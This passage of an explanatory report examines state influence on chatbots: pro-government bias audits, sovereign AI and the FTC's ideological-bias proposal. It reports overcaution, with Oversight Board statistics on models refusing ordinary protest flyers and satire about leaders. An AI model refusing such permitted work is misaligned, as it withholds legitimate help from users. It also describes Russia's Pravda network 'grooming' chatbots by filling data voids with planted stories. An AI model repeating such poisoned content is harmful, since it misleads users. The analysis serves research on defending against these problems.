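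Most of the audits date from 2023 to early 2025. Messing (2026), one of the paper's co-authors, reports a repeat with current models. All of them still give more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Across 38 countries, answers tend to be more favourable where the press is less free (a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers). The new models also complete many more of the official phrases. That alone doesn't show that their training data contained more official text, since larger models memorise more of all their training data. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is directly subject to Chinese rules, gave the most favourable answers of the nine models in both languages.

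Developers can try to filter such text out. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes how the developers of a model for European languages did this with Russian web pages. They excluded state-controlled sites and also filtered by topic, because Russian law suppresses opposing views on subjects such as gay rights, so the views that remain online don't represent what Russians think. Filtering by topic addresses distortion that a list of banned sites would miss, but it requires developers to decide which subjects a government has distorted.

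The nationality of the people who adapt a model does not reliably predict its answers. In *Friend or Foe?*, Kamińska and Klynina (2026) tested open-weight models with questions that contained Russian disinformation. A model adapted for Ukrainian users resisted it least when the questions were in Russian, while one adapted for Russian users rejected it most firmly.

### Refusing to criticise a government

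Favourable answers are one sign of state influence, and refusing to help critics could be another. In March 2026, the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models from six companies for *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). It asked the models to write a protest flyer or a satirical poem about national leaders and institutions. They refused 34% of requests about five places that punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and 14% of requests about five that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States).

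The Board sent its requests in English from an Australian address, and most of the servers were in the United States. None of the restrictive laws applied to the user. The averages hide large differences between models:

| Model | Developer | Refused, restrictive places | Refused, permissive places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 59% | 16% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 35% | 7% |
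| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 30% | 4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 30% | 1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 30% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 24% | 23% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Google | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | xAI | 0% | 0% |

Two Google models behaved quite differently, although they presumably learned from much of the same web. State media in the training data therefore can't be the whole explanation, and how each company trains its model to refuse probably matters more.

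The models' opinions are also evidence that they hadn't absorbed a liking for these governments. When the Board asked whether users should support a government, the models were more likely to say yes for permissive places than for restrictive ones. They did advise against joining protests in restrictive places, but often because of the danger to the protester. The same concern may explain many of the refusals, since someone who writes a flyer against the king of Thailand can go to prison. Gemini 3 Pro mentioned the Thai law against insulting the monarch in one refusal, though a model's stated reason isn't reliable evidence of the real one.

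Taiwan protects free speech, but the models refused more requests about its authorities than about those of any other permissive place. It seems more likely that the models treat the whole subject as dangerous than that Chinese influence caused the refusals, because Beijing would welcome a flyer against Taiwan's president. The Board's table on Taiwan also appears to have the names of the Google and DeepSeek models swapped, since only then do its figures agree with the rates in the rest of the report. If so, DeepSeek-V3 refused 25% of the requests about Taiwan and under 3% of those about the other permissive places.

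The Board says it can't determine the cause, which could be the training data, the companies' later training, deliberate restrictions or a mixture. Its test used only two kinds of request for critical material and covered ten places, which the Board chose itself. A researcher could test whether a law against insulting the government matters by describing the same invented government to a model twice, once with such a law and once without.

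### The Pravda network

The best-known possible case of a deliberate attempt to influence foreign chatbots comes from Russia. Pravda ("truth") is a network of websites that look like local news outlets in many countries. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, the sites carry little original writing and republish Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers. The network had about 150 sites and published 3.6 million articles in 2024. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a non-profit, suggested that the network's real audience was AI models, and called the tactic "LLM grooming" (LLM means large language model).

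A month later, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that the ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*). The chatbots debunked the claims 48% of the time and gave no answer 18% of the time, according to Gizmodo's *Russia Is Grooming Global AI Models to Cite Propaganda Sources*. NewsGuard also quoted John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who had told Russian officials that "we can actually change worldwide AI".

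The test covered 15 false claims, and the percentages are consistent with 450 answers, three from each chatbot on each claim. In its audits, NewsGuard normally asks about each claim once as a neutral user, once as a user who already believes it, and once as a propagandist who wants help spreading it. If it did so here, a third of the answers were responses to the propagandist prompts, so 33% is a poor estimate of what ordinary users see.

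Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found much lower rates than NewsGuard. In April 2025 they asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions, four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, and collected 416 answers. Of these, 5% supported a false claim and 8% linked to a Pravda site. Most of the answers with Pravda links described the claim as unverified or as coming from a disinformation campaign, but about a third presented it as one side of conflicting reports. The researchers also criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full questions and for counting some answers that had flagged a claim as false.

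Three of the 13 questions were about well-known false claims that the press had widely debunked, and none of the 96 answers to these linked to Pravda. All 34 links were in the 320 answers to narrow questions, such as those about supposed biological laboratories in Armenia. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the problem is mainly "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little, so a search finds whatever else exists. In their view, successful grooming would have produced links for all kinds of question.

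That last step is doubtful. A propagandist who invents a story about a laboratory in Armenia creates a subject that no reliable newspaper has covered, and a network that publishes millions of articles can fill thousands of such gaps. Deliberate planting would therefore produce the pattern that the researchers found. Their result is better evidence that people who ask ordinary questions about the war rarely encounter Pravda's stories.

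*Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), a report from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, covers 300 answers that ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek gave to questions asked in five languages about the war in Ukraine. Russian state media, or sites linked to the Russian state or its intelligence services, appeared in 18% of the answers. The rate was 11% for neutral questions, 18% for slanted ones and 24% for those that demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view. Only two links in all the answers led to the Pravda network.

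The 18% figure is based on citations, and a chatbot can cite the Russian foreign ministry to report what it claims. But many of the outlets the chatbots linked to are under EU sanctions. The figures also suggest that well-known state outlets matter more than Pravda, at least for general questions about the war. Language made little difference in these tests, unlike in the tests of questions about China, perhaps because the chatbots searched the web and often found the same English pages.

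### Thin coverage since 2025

Later tests support the idea that coverage matters most. GDI, which rates the risk of disinformation on news sites, commissioned *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (October 2026), which deliberately chose subjects with little or no mainstream coverage. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in 70% of 128 answers, and Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, did so in 71%.

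On subjects in the news, chatbots do much better. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions about recent false claims from Russia, China and Iran. The chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time and failed less often than the first page of search results. The summaries that Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo place above their results did worse than ordinary links. Unlike NewsGuard's 2025 test, this one left out questions from would-be propagandists, which makes its result look better.

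The think tank Demos studied how five models handled claims from a single EU-sanctioned outlet, the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which the late mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin founded. Demos reported in July 2026 that about one in six of the 3,000 answers supported the claims, another 31% used them without mentioning where they came from, and 52% refuted them.

Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez (2026) report in *Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem* that the Pravda network has grown to nearly 300 sites and published 6.3 million articles in 2025. They also report that in April 2026 Claude repeated pro-Kremlin claims in 3 of 20 answers to ordinary users and cited Russian state-affiliated sources each time. They call this a sharp increase, but with only 20 answers, the true rate could be anywhere between about 3% and 38%. Marc Faddoul, who directs the research group AI Forensics, told them that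 news coverage of the network may be helping it, because articles that link to its sites to expose them can raise the sites' position in search results.

Chatbot companies could block the network's sites, and both GDI and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue recommend blocklists. A blocklist would stop chatbots from linking directly to Pravda or RT, but not to copies on other sites. When the institute asked ChatGPT in Italian, Spanish and German for a list of Ukrainian war crimes, ChatGPT cited the same RT article each time, as reprinted on a little-known Azerbaijani website.

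## The debate over sovereign AI

In most countries, the companies behind chatbots are American or Chinese, and they decide whether to use a blocklist to limit the sources their chatbots use. Many governments therefore want AI systems under their own control, which they call sovereign AI. They use the term for quite different aims, from owning data centres to deciding what a model may say about the nation's past.

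### What a country can control

The American chipmaker Nvidia, which earns money when governments build data centres, describes sovereign AI as a nation's ability to produce AI with its own infrastructure, data, workforce and business networks. Unlike Nvidia's definition, Vladimir Putin's also covers the content of the AI's answers. In November 2025, Putin called critical dependence on foreign AI unacceptable and spoke of "state, technological, and value-based sovereignty", according to Sokolov's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI*.

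Russian leaders disagree on how many countries have sovereign AI. That same month, Alexander Vedyakhin, the first deputy chief executive of Sberbank, counted seven with home-grown AI, the Reuters journalists Fabrichnaya and Bryanski reported. Six months later Putin counted three that could develop their own models, according to Bryanski and Fabrichnaya's *Russia's Sberbank offers AI model to Global South states*. The two men must have used different criteria, since four countries can hardly have lost the ability in six months.

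A state can control the output of AI models without controlling the hardware they run on, as Russia does. In December 2025 the Russian manufacturer Delta Computers presented what it called the country's most powerful AI platform. The platform's data sheet lists Intel processors and up to 20 Nvidia H200 accelerators, although export bans cover both. Russian industry hopes to master 28-nanometre chips, a technology from 2011, by 2030.

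Taiwan, by contrast, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, but this gives it no say in how AI models answer questions. When its factories stopped supplying Russia in 2022, more than 300,000 Russian-designed processors were stranded on the island, according to The Russia Program. A Taiwanese member of parliament tested 17 models on a short benchmark about Taiwan's status, and 15 failed.

Bulgaria has neither chip factories nor a large AI company, but INSAIT, a research institute in Sofia, publishes open models specialised in the history, culture and language of Bulgaria and Ukraine. It built earlier versions on Google's Gemma, so Google controlled all but the last stage of training.

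Companies can sell each of these layers separately. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) compares the trade with countries' earlier struggles for sovereign oil and warns that buyers may acquire new vulnerabilities. A government that buys a data centre full of Nvidia chips, for instance, needs Nvidia again when the chips wear out.

### The fear of being cut off

Russian officials argue that a foreign supplier can switch off a country's AI, and recent experience supports them. Microsoft, Oracle and SAP suspended deliveries and support after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Hospitals, banks and power companies had built their systems on those products and could not replace them quickly. Even a government that expects no sanctions might want to know how long its tax office could work without its main supplier.

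Vedyakhin now makes the same argument about China. In July 2026, when a Chinese news outlet asked about possible limits on access to advanced Chinese models, he said he expected tighter rules rather than a complete cut-off, and that Russian companies had built their models as a sovereign stack "independent of external suppliers". *Alexander Vedyakhin commented on the potential risks in the event of restrictions* (2026), from the Russian industry association AI Alliance, reports these remarks and offers T-Bank's T-Lite and T-Pro as evidence. T-Bank built both on Alibaba's Qwen, which makes them poor evidence of independence. The bank had a good reason to start from existing models, which it says saves up to 90% of the cost of training from scratch.

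In December 2025 the Russian technology entrepreneur Igor Ashmanov warned Putin that officials who use Western chatbots at work will leak state secrets. The risk is plausible, and it is the same for a French official using DeepSeek's app. A model that runs on the ministry's own computers would solve the problem, whatever country its developer came from.

### The claim that models carry values

Officials in both countries also argue that foreign models bring foreign values. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 says that suppliers should respect the sovereignty and laws of the countries where they sell AI, and it opposes using AI to manipulate opinion or interfere in other countries' affairs. Read broadly, that objection could cover an American chatbot that tells a user in Shanghai about the Tiananmen massacre.

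The factual part of the claim is probably right, because if a few thousand articles from Chinese state media can shift a model's answers, a training set made mostly of English web pages should affect them too. People outside government also make this point. The Turkish scholars Bozkaya and Vergili (2025) argue that large technology companies present certain languages and cultural forms as universal and leave other societies culturally dependent. Someone in Ankara who asks a chatbot about family law or religious holidays has reason to object if the answer assumes they live in the United States.

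The case for replacing foreign chatbots doesn't by itself justify letting the state choose the replacement. Konstantin Malofeev, a Russian nationalist ideologue, wants a model trained on Orthodox texts, a sixteenth-century manual of household rules and the works of the ultranationalist philosopher Alexander Dugin. Many Russians would find that model at least as foreign as ChatGPT.

The two arguments also support different laws. The new Russian law's conditions on owners, data centres and repeatable training all help protect Russia if a supplier cuts it off, but its check for conformity with traditional values does not. The danger of sanctions therefore does not justify the check, which has to rest on the claim that the state knows the nation's values and may impose them.

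### Independence without a test of opinions

Several European projects pursue independence without any such check. Since September 2022, 14 European research institutes and computing centres have been building the Open Web Index with €8.5 million from the European Union. They opened a pilot version in June 2025. The project aims to separate crawling and indexing the web, the expensive part of a search engine, from ranking, which is cheaper. Many companies could then rank the same index in different ways, so no single owner or government would decide which results come first.

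European companies have already seen a need for their own search index. Small search engines have long bought their results from Microsoft, which closed its standard Bing search API in August 2025. The Berlin search company Ecosia and its French competitor Qwant agreed in 2024 to build an index together.

A shared index avoids part of the problem that made Sputnik and Jike fail, because it doesn't need a mass audience of its own. But the engines that use it still need clicks to train their ranking, and €8.5 million is far less than even Sputnik cost.

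In September 2025, two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released the language model Apertus, along with its weights, its training recipe and what is needed to reconstruct its training data. Outsiders can therefore repeat the whole training process, and this repeatability is also Russia's hardest condition for a sovereign model. The Swiss trained Apertus on Nvidia chips, and no ministry approved the views expressed in its answers.

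Poorer countries face a harder choice, because few can pay to train a model at all. The Russian scholar Pantserev (2026), in *AI-technologies as a Basis for Ensuring Technological Sovereignty*, suggests that companies in the Eurasian Economic Union, a bloc of five former Soviet states, develop models together because training one from scratch costs too much for each company alone. *The Kremlin*, an article from the Indian think tank Gateway House, treats Russia as an example for countries that want AI outside the American and Chinese mainstream. It points out that under sanctions Russia built its own models, a medical imaging platform that 2,000 hospitals use, and an AI alliance with 28 member countries. But the article also counts chips among the things Russia makes for itself, and the Delta machine shows the limits of that claim.

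Rafael Grohmann offers a more sceptical view from the left in AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026). He says that states try to use digital sovereignty against the big technology companies, which then sell it back to them. He thinks the dispute between states and companies leaves out the question of who benefits. A ministry can run its own model in its own data centre and still give citizens no way of knowing what the model withholds from them.

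### Does the word lend respectability to censorship?

Critics worry more about the language used to describe AI than about any particular law. Asmolov (2026), in *The rise of AI sovereignty*, analysed Putin's public statements and found AI framed in three ways: as a tool of domination, as a cultural threat when it comes from the West, and as a guarantee of an efficient state. Asmolov explains the effect with "reflexive control", a concept from Soviet strategic thought that means shaping an opponent's perceptions so that they freely make the choice one wants. Governments that often hear AI compared to the nuclear bomb may treat it as a matter of security and survival, and see rights as a luxury. Vedyakhin has spoken of a new "nuclear club" of countries with their own language models.

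Asmolov's evidence shows how Putin talks, but it can't show that ministers in Brasília or Brussels got the idea of sovereign AI from him. They had other reasons to want it. Grohmann links the rise of digital sovereignty to the growing power of the platforms, especially after the 2016 American election. One could test Asmolov's theory by checking whether the Russian framing appears earlier, or more often, in the AI strategies of countries that deal closely with Moscow. Asmolov wants to separate the legitimate concerns of the Global South from authoritarian influence.

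Freedom House, an American organisation that grades countries on internet freedom, warned in 2020 that governments were racing towards "cyber sovereignty", with national rules that restrict the flow of information across borders. Ukraine Crisis Media Center's *Sovereign Intelligence* compares "sovereign AI" with "sovereign democracy", a phrase the Kremlin used in the 2000s for a system with elections but little competition. The comparison is apt for the values check. The centre's claim that Russian AI is inaccessible to external audit is too strong, because Sberbank publishes the weights of its main model.

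### Sberbank's offer

Sberbank markets sovereign AI to governments in Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania that want their own models but can't afford to build them. Vedyakhin told Reuters in June 2026 that the model would at first be slower and less clever than Anthropic's or DeepSeek's, "but it will align with your values". The new Russian law supports this effort by making it an aim of state policy to promote Russian models abroad.

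The known deals are modest. www1.ru's *Sber launches AI servers for lease* (2026) describes the first 36-month lease of a server with GigaChat preinstalled, to a Russian property developer. According to Mid-East.info's *Sber sees partnership prospects with the UAE*, Sberbank has also spoken of bilingual services with partners in the United Arab Emirates, but only as a prospect.

Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling*, an analysis from the American think tank, points out that the law never specifies what a foreign government would own or control. A buyer should therefore ask who holds the weights, the updates, the filters, the logs and the off switch. The answers depend on how Sberbank delivers the model, and for the leased server they are guesses that a contract could change:

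| | Service run from Russia | Leased server on site | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Sberbank | A copy on site, under the lease | Buyer |
| Updates | Sberbank | Probably Sberbank | Buyer, from what Sberbank publishes |
| Filters | Sberbank | Negotiable | Buyer |
| Logs | Sberbank, under Russian law | Buyer, unless technicians connect remotely | Buyer |
| Off switch | Sberbank | End of the lease or of support | Nobody outside the country |

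Access to a model's weights matters most. Sberbank released its flagship model, GigaChat 3.5 Ultra, as open source in July 2026, according to *Sber launches GigaChat 3.5 Ultra as open source AI* (Mitchell, 2026). Its 432 billion parameters fill 432 gigabytes at eight bits each, so a user needs at least four Nvidia H200 chips, with 141 gigabytes of memory apiece, just to hold the weights. That is a large purchase for a small ministry but trivial next to the cost of training.

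The need for updates creates a slower form of dependence. A downloaded model keeps working, but its training data doesn't cover later events, and someone has to fix security faults in the software around it. If only Sberbank's engineers can do that, the buyer will need them every year.

Filters raise the question of whose values the model aligns with. Russia's deputy digital minister, Alexander Shoitov, said in April 2026 that AI should have censorship mechanisms for both questions and answers. A foreign buyer may want to remove these or add its own. The Atlantic Council notes that an authoritarian government could ask Sberbank for a chatbot that suppresses opposition material and flags citizens who ask about it. That government would gain real control over the chatbot, but its citizens would have less control than if they used ChatGPT.

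A chatbot's logs show what officials and citizens asked it. Russian law gives the state extensive access to data that Russian companies hold, so a service run from Moscow would expose questions from another country's ministries to Russian agencies. Kiselev (2026), in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, thinks the fear of such exposure alone keeps international companies away from Russian providers, and calls GigaChat a niche product for the domestic market, mainly the state sector.

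Buyers of Russian AI could also lose access because Russian data centres are now military targets, as the October attack on Yandex showed. They would be paying a bank under American and European sanctions, so they could have trouble sending the money.

If Kenya's government applied the standard for sovereign models in Russian law, it would insist on Kenyan data centres and reject the service run from Moscow. Only the downloadable model would meet the standard, and it is free. Sberbank could then sell help with installing the model and training it on local text, in competition with anyone who offers the same for Qwen or DeepSeek.

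### American pressure on model content

Democratic governments also try to influence what search engines and chatbots show people. In March 2022 the European Union banned the Russian outlets RT and Sputnik and required search engines to delist them. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order against "woke AI" in the models that federal agencies buy, which listed critical race theory and systemic racism among the objectionable ideas. A second order, in December, directed the Federal Trade Commission to explain when the consumer law it enforces overrides state laws that require changes to models' "truthful outputs". Its main target was a Colorado law against discrimination by algorithms.

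On 1 July 2026 the FTC voted 2–0 to propose a policy statement under which an AI company that secretly steers its product's answers towards an ideological goal deceives its customers, violating Section 5 of the FTC Act. The FTC reasons that users rely on AI companies' claims, open or implied, that their products give the best answers they can. One example of deception is a developer who trains a model to correct "historical injustices" in the facts. A company can avoid the charge by disclosing its aims, and the law firm Reed Smith (2026) reads the proposal as asking for clear, conspicuous and repeated notices.

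In *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, Moriarty (2026) points out that this theory covers companies' claims about their models, not the models' output. A company could make its chatbot as left-wing as it liked, provided it told people. On this reading, the proposal resembles ordinary consumer protection. Sayyed (2026), in a partly supportive reply, agrees that AI products are not exempt from deception law.

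The theory would also apply to some of the models described in earlier sections. A Chinese chatbot that calls itself objective in the United States but recites Party positions on Taiwan would be a better example than most of the FTC's own, nearly all of which are hypothetical. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, made a similar suggestion in *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026). It wants companies to tell users when an answer relies heavily on the media of an adversary state, and to keep records of where their data come from.

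Most of the published objections rest on the First Amendment. Three digital rights groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), argue that the government cannot order a developer to return a model to its unaltered state, because no such state exists. A model is hardly usable after its first training, and every later step involves somebody's choice about which answers are better. The groups compare the policy to an agency deciding whether a newspaper's editorial line needs a warning label. They also cite *Zhang v. Baidu.com*, the New York ruling that protected Baidu's choice of search results, to defend American chatbots against the US government. The conservative Washington Legal Foundation says in *WLF Urges FTC to Withdraw Unconstitutional “Ideological Bias” Proposal* (2026) that the Constitution forbids a "Federal Truth Commission".

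The three groups add that a future commission could use the same power against a model's answers on vaccines or the climate. Moriarty objects more narrowly that the FTC relies on promises companies never made in words, although in an earlier case, *International Harvester*, it refused to treat pure silence as deception because the idea would have no limit. In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, consumer lawyers at the National Consumer Law Center dispute the premise that removing bias makes a system less accurate.

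The comparison with China is weak on procedure, because an American company needs no approval before it launches a chatbot, it can fight the FTC in court, and critics put their objections on the public record. The comment period closed on 31 July, and no final statement seems to have followed. The comparison is stronger on incentives. Vague rules lead Chinese search engines to block too much, and "ideological objectives" is also vague. A cautious developer in California might drop a safeguard against discrimination without ever hearing from the FTC.

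Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, argues that the commission is focusing on the wrong problem. In the Oversight Board's tests, the models refused 45% of requests for material critical of China's rulers.

### Where the sides part

Russian officials and American civil liberties groups agree that no AI model is neutral. Vedyakhin concludes that each state should have a model with its own values, while the civil liberties groups conclude that the state should stay out. More research on bias won't settle this disagreement, which is about who may choose a model's bias and whether people can switch to a different model if they dislike the choice.

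The FTC treats accuracy as a baseline that customers expect and a hidden agenda as a departure from it. This standard suits factual questions, such as the date of a battle, but works badly for questions of interpretation, such as whether the battle was a liberation. The American proposal also makes disclosure the remedy. This is its biggest difference from the Chinese rules, under which a developer cannot avoid a ban by disclosing its views.

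Supporters of sovereign AI also disagree about how much quality a hospital, for example, should give up for a model that no outsider can switch off. Estimates of Russia's lag vary widely. Pantserev puts it about a year behind Western developers, while a centre at Moscow's Higher School of Economics that monitors AI for the government puts it three to five years behind the United States and China. If the lag is one year, the loss of quality looks small for many uses. Five years is a very long time in this field, and a doctor would notice the difference.

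### Safeguards

The simplest proposal is to publish government removal requests. The Oversight Board wants AI companies to disclose government requests that affect a model's output at any stage, explain how they responded, and publish a policy for demands that conflict with human rights law. Google has long published counts of the requests it receives about search. But much censorship involves no request. Microsoft probably adopted Bing's rule against the character for Xi on its own to avoid trouble, so a list of official requests would have omitted it. Notices to users, such as Yandex's 2022 message about links missing under Russian law, cover more cases because they can apply whenever a company removes results, whether or not a government asked it to.

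Outside audits can find what companies don't report, but the auditor has to test both the model and the service, because a filter like Moonshot's isn't in the weights. A government that buys a model could require both kinds of access in the contract, along with the right to publish the results. FDD's labels for state media would help less than they seem to, because so much official text reaches models through other websites.

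When users run an open-weight model on their own hardware, its developer can't cut off their access or log their queries. The model still has any slant the developer trained into it, as DeepSeek's R1 showed, but open weights let others find the slant and train it away. Access to newer models also depends on the developer's continued willingness to publish the weights.

Using several suppliers protects against that only if they are unlikely to leave together. If two suppliers each had a 10% chance of withdrawing within ten years and decided independently, the chance of losing both would be 1%. In 2022, however, Microsoft, Oracle and SAP did not decide independently. A careful government would therefore combine suppliers from different jurisdictions, perhaps using an American service for ordinary work and downloading Chinese and European models that it can run itself. Asking all of them the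 same political question is also an easy way to audit them. Citizens can do the same where the law lets them. Russia dropped its plan to ban foreign models, while China can block any foreign chatbot that doesn't follow its rules.
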